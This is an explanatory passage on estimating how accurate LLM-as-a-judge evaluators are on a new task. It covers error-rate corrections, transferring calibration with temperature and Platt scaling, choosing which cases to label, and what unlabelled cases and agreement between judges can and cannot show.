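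This correction is only as accurate as the error rates used in it. If s and f come from the old task and the judge accepts 60% of the wrong answers on the new one, it will accept 88% of all the answers, and the formula will estimate that 87% are correct when the true figure is 80%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that its proposed diagnostics would not detect this kind of mismatch. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating both rates from cases that people have also marked, and widening the confidence interval to allow for errors in those estimates.

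Once people are marking new cases, though, they could mark a random sample of answers and skip the judge. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches with eight models that checked each other's answers to exam questions. The judge reduced the number of human labels needed in only 6 of 56 pairings on MMLU-Pro, a set of text questions, and in none on MMMU-Pro, whose questions include images. Reductions were this rare even though the comparison favoured the judge by assuming unlimited free verdicts and a ready supply of correct and wrong answers to test the judge on.

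A judge's high accuracy doesn't guarantee that it will reduce the number of human labels needed. Claude Sonnet 5 judged about 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but a judge that accepted every answer would have scored about 81%, because that is the share of questions GPT-5.5 answered correctly. Correcting Sonnet's count of correct answers would take four times as many human labels as checking the answers directly.

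### Does a correction for overconfidence carry over?

A user may also want to know how much to trust each verdict. If a judge is overconfident on the old task, a simple formula can lower its stated confidence, and the user may hope the same formula works on the new task.

In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) tested this with 13 judges and eight domains, including mathematics, code, summaries and yes-or-no questions. Each judge read a question, a reference answer and a small model's answer, then gave the probability that the small model's answer was correct. The researchers fitted a correction on one domain and applied it to another, for every ordered pair of domains. They repeated this for some judges with answers from a second small model, for 1,176 transfers in total.

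They compared several corrections, including the standard temperature scaling and Platt scaling. Temperature scaling divides the logarithm of the odds by a number T. A confidence of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, and with T = 2 these become √9 to 1, or 3 to 1, which is a confidence of 75%. A confidence of 50% doesn't change.

Platt scaling also multiplies the odds by a constant. If that constant is 1/3, the 3 to 1 becomes 1 to 1, and the judge's 90% becomes 50%. This lets Platt scaling correct a judge whose probabilities are too high on average, as well as one that is overconfident. But the best constant depends partly on the share of answers in the old domain that were correct, which may be quite different in the new domain.

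The table shows how these two performed in the main 448 transfers, which used eight small judges. As with the forecasters, a lower Brier score is better. A correction counts as harmful if its Brier score was worse than that of the judge's raw confidence.

| Correction | Cases used to fit it | Average Brier score | Transfers harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.41 | |
| Temperature | 24 from one old domain | 0.27 | 13% |
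| Temperature | 168 from seven old domains | 0.25 | 17% |
| Temperature | 16 from the new domain | 0.24 | 9% |
| Platt | 24 from one old domain | 0.36 | 34% |
| Platt | 16 from the new domain | 0.28 | 12% |

Afrin and Shihab's abstract compares the 9% harm rate for temperature scaling using 16 new labels with the 34% rate for Platt scaling using old ones, so both the method and the labels differ. With temperature scaling, new labels reduced the harm rate only from 13% to 9%, and the confidence intervals overlap heavily. With Platt scaling, new labels reduced it from 34% to 12%. New labels therefore mattered most for Platt scaling, which depends on the share of correct answers. About a fifth of the Platt corrections fitted on old domains gave every answer about the same probability, almost regardless of the judge's confidence.

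The corrected scores are still poor. The best Brier score in the table is 0.24, and a judge that gave every answer a probability of 50% would score 0.25. The judges' confidence only weakly predicted which answers were correct (AUROC 0.61), and a correction that only rescales confidence can't improve that. So most of the benefit may have come from lowering very overconfident judges' confidence in all their answers.

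Afrin and Shihab also asked whether the "accuracy gap" could predict when a correction would fail. This gap is the difference between the old and new domains in the share of judged answers that are correct. If 70% are correct in the old domain and 40% in the new one, the gap is 30 points, however often the judge is right. The gap correlated at 0.25 with how much worse Platt scaling made the Brier score, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.55. When the answers came from the second small model, the correlation was 0.09. The judge's raw Brier score on the 16 new cases was a better warning sign with both sets of answers.

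A large gap can still prove that a correction has failed if the average confidence hasn't moved to match. If 40% of the new answers are correct and the corrected probabilities average 70%, those probabilities must be wrong by at least 30 points on average. Afrin and Shihab turned this into a formal test, but even with 1,024 labels from each domain, it detected only 13% of the corrections that were off by more than 10 points. They think anyone with 16 labels should use them to fit a new correction instead.

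The study has serious limits. Each domain had only 40 items, with 24 of them used for the final test, so the result of any single transfer is very noisy. Twelve of the 13 judges were open models with at most about 9 billion parameters. The judges also saw a reference answer, which a user wouldn't have on a task where nobody knows the correct answers.

A correction fitted on an old domain may harm stronger judges more. Four somewhat larger judges had a better raw Brier score (0.30), and Platt scaling fitted on an old domain made it worse in 55% of transfers. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose raw score was 0.23, the old Platt correction worsened the score by 0.05 on average, while one fitted on 16 new labels improved it by 0.05. That is only one judge, but the pattern makes sense because a correction can easily worsen probabilities that were already fairly good.

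### Choosing which cases to label

If a user can get labels for only a few cases, it may help to choose those cases carefully instead of at random. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to choose them for judges that give scores, such as 1 to 5 for coherence.

1. The judge and several other language models score every item in the pile.
2. A program calculates how strongly the judge's scores correlate with the other models' scores over the whole pile.
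3. It draws 20 random subsets of the size the user can afford, and picks the one in which that correlation is closest to the figure for the whole pile.
4. People score the items in that subset, and their correlation with the judge is the estimate.

The hope is that a subset typical of the judge's agreement with other models will also be typical of its agreement with people.

Unell and colleagues tested the method with five judges on 15 sets of human ratings, using 5 to 50 labels. The average error was 18.7% lower than with random selection, and the method needed 32.5% fewer labels to reach the same error. When results were averaged over 40 trials, the method beat random selection in 84% of comparisons. But a user labels only one subset, and in single trials the method won only 54% of the time. With 50 labels, it had no advantage, winning 47% to 53% of the time depending on the correlation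 measure.

So the method improves the estimate with little extra effort for someone with ten labels, but ten labels are still too few for a good test. It also estimates how closely a judge's scores follow people's scores, not how often the judge is right. On two of the four measures, a judge that marked every item one point too low could still get a perfect result. Because the final subset isn't a random sample, the usual confidence interval no longer applies.

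Grouping cases by the evaluator's confidence is safer, because the user still samples at random within each group. Choi and colleagues grouped GPT-5.5's exam answers this way and checked 200 of them. When each group's share of the 200 matched its share of all the answers, the typical error in estimated accuracy was 2.5 points. A simple random sample of 200 would have an error of about 2.8 points. Taking equal numbers from every group was much worse, at 4.6 points, because it used many of the labels on groups with very few answers. The method doesn't require the confidence to be calibrated, and it would also work for a judge's verdicts.

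Known answers can also serve as examples that improve an evaluator. *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (2026) tested programs that grade how relevant a passage is to a search topic. Sixteen labelled passages per topic raised agreement with human graders by 0.10 to 0.17, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. More than half of the gain came from the first four, one for each grade. Labels for the three passages that a keyword search ranked highest changed agreement by at most 0.03. Four well-chosen examples may do a lot to show an evaluator where the lines between grades fall, although four cases would be almost worthless as a test. A user who uses some labelled cases as examples needs different ones for the test, because the evaluator has already seen the answers to the examples.

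### What unlabelled cases can show

New work whose correct ratings are unknown is usually plentiful, so researchers have tried to use it to predict accuracy. One method gives more weight to old cases that resemble the new ones. Suppose a judge is right on 95% of short history answers and 70% of long ones. If 10% of the history answers are long, its accuracy in history is 92.5%. If 30% of the economics answers are long, its predicted accuracy in economics is 87.5%.

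This prediction assumes that the judge is as accurate on long economics answers as on long history answers. It also requires old cases that resemble the new ones. Afrin and Shihab tried a version of the method, and it worked on artificial data where both conditions held. It changed nothing on real domains, because their questions shared so little vocabulary that a simple program could nearly always tell which domain a question came from.

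Afrin and Shihab also prove that no method can guarantee calibrated confidence from unlabelled cases without some assumption of this sort. For example, suppose all the new cases look identical and the judge gives them all the same confidence. Either 25% or 75% of the answers could be correct, and a user who sees only the unlabelled cases can't tell which, so any method must give the same probability in both situations. If it gives 50%, it is wrong by 25 points either way, and any other figure is wrong by more than 25 points in one of the two.

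The proof rules out a guarantee, but unlabelled cases may still help in practice. Rammouz, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?*, tried to predict where a classifier would do best. The classifiers labelled tweets from 15 American cities as offensive or not, or sorted reviews from 15 Amazon product categories by sentiment. The researchers trained a second model on one city or category to predict which labels would be wrong, then ranked the others by how many errors it predicted.

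| Model predicting the errors | Average rank correlation, cities | Average rank correlation, product categories |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.64 | −0.02 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.63 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.53 | −0.09 |
| Linear model | 0.13 | 0.35 |

Rammouz and colleagues attribute the better results for cities partly to accuracy varying more between cities (a standard deviation of 2.8 points) than between product categories (1.5 points). When domains have nearly equal accuracy, small errors can easily change their ranking. The best language-model judges are hard to rank for the same reason.

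The table also shows that the error predictors' own reliability didn't carry over. Gemma-3-12B had the highest correlation for cities but was useless for product categories. A user who chose it for its results on tweets would have needed labelled reviews to discover this. The study ranked domains for a given classifier, so it doesn't show whether the method could rank several evaluators on a new task. Even a correct ranking of domains wouldn't show how accurate the classifier was in any one domain.

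### With no known answers at all

A few conclusions need no known answers, only logic. Suppose two judges each mark the same 100 answers as right or wrong, and they disagree on 30. Exactly one of them is wrong in each disagreement, so they make at least 30 errors between them and can't both be more than 85% accurate. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) develops this reasoning for any number of judges and possible verdicts. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) uses it to build an alarm that goes off only when at least one judge must be below a standard the user has set.

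When the alarm goes off, at least one of the two judges is always bad, but the alarm doesn't show which one. Both judges could also be bad when it doesn't go off. If they had agreed on all 100 answers, for example, both could have been right every time or wrong every time.

Agreement becomes informative if the judges make their errors independently. Suppose three equally accurate judges mark answers as right or wrong, and each pair agrees on 82% of them. If their errors are independent and equally likely on right and wrong answers, the accuracy p must satisfy

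p² + (1 − p)² = 0.82

If the judges are better than chance, their accuracy p is 90%. But if 15% of the answers contain a trap that fools all three judges, and their errors are independent only on the rest, they could agree just as often with an accuracy of only 75%. The three sets of verdicts would not reliably reveal the trap.

Language-model judges probably share such traps. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) points to overlapping training data, similar designs and reused prompts. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tests whether judges err independently after accounting for the correct answer and the item's difficulty, and finds that a panel of nine was worth only about two independent judges. An accuracy figure based on agreement between language models is therefore probably too high.

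The other option is to rely on the evaluator's record. Suppose its accuracy has been measured well on ten other tasks, with an average of 80% and a standard deviation of 8 points between tasks. If the new task is like another random draw from the same collection, the evaluator's accuracy on it has a 95% chance of being between about 61% and 99%. With the same average and spread but only four earlier tasks, the range would be about 52% to 100%.

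That range depends entirely on the assumption that the new task differs from the old ones no more than they differ from each other, an assumption that unlabelled cases can't confirm. Even when it is true, the record on ten tasks gives about the same margin of error as a local test with 17 known answers. Checking 17 cases is often feasible, and the result would be valid whether or not the new task resembled the old ones.
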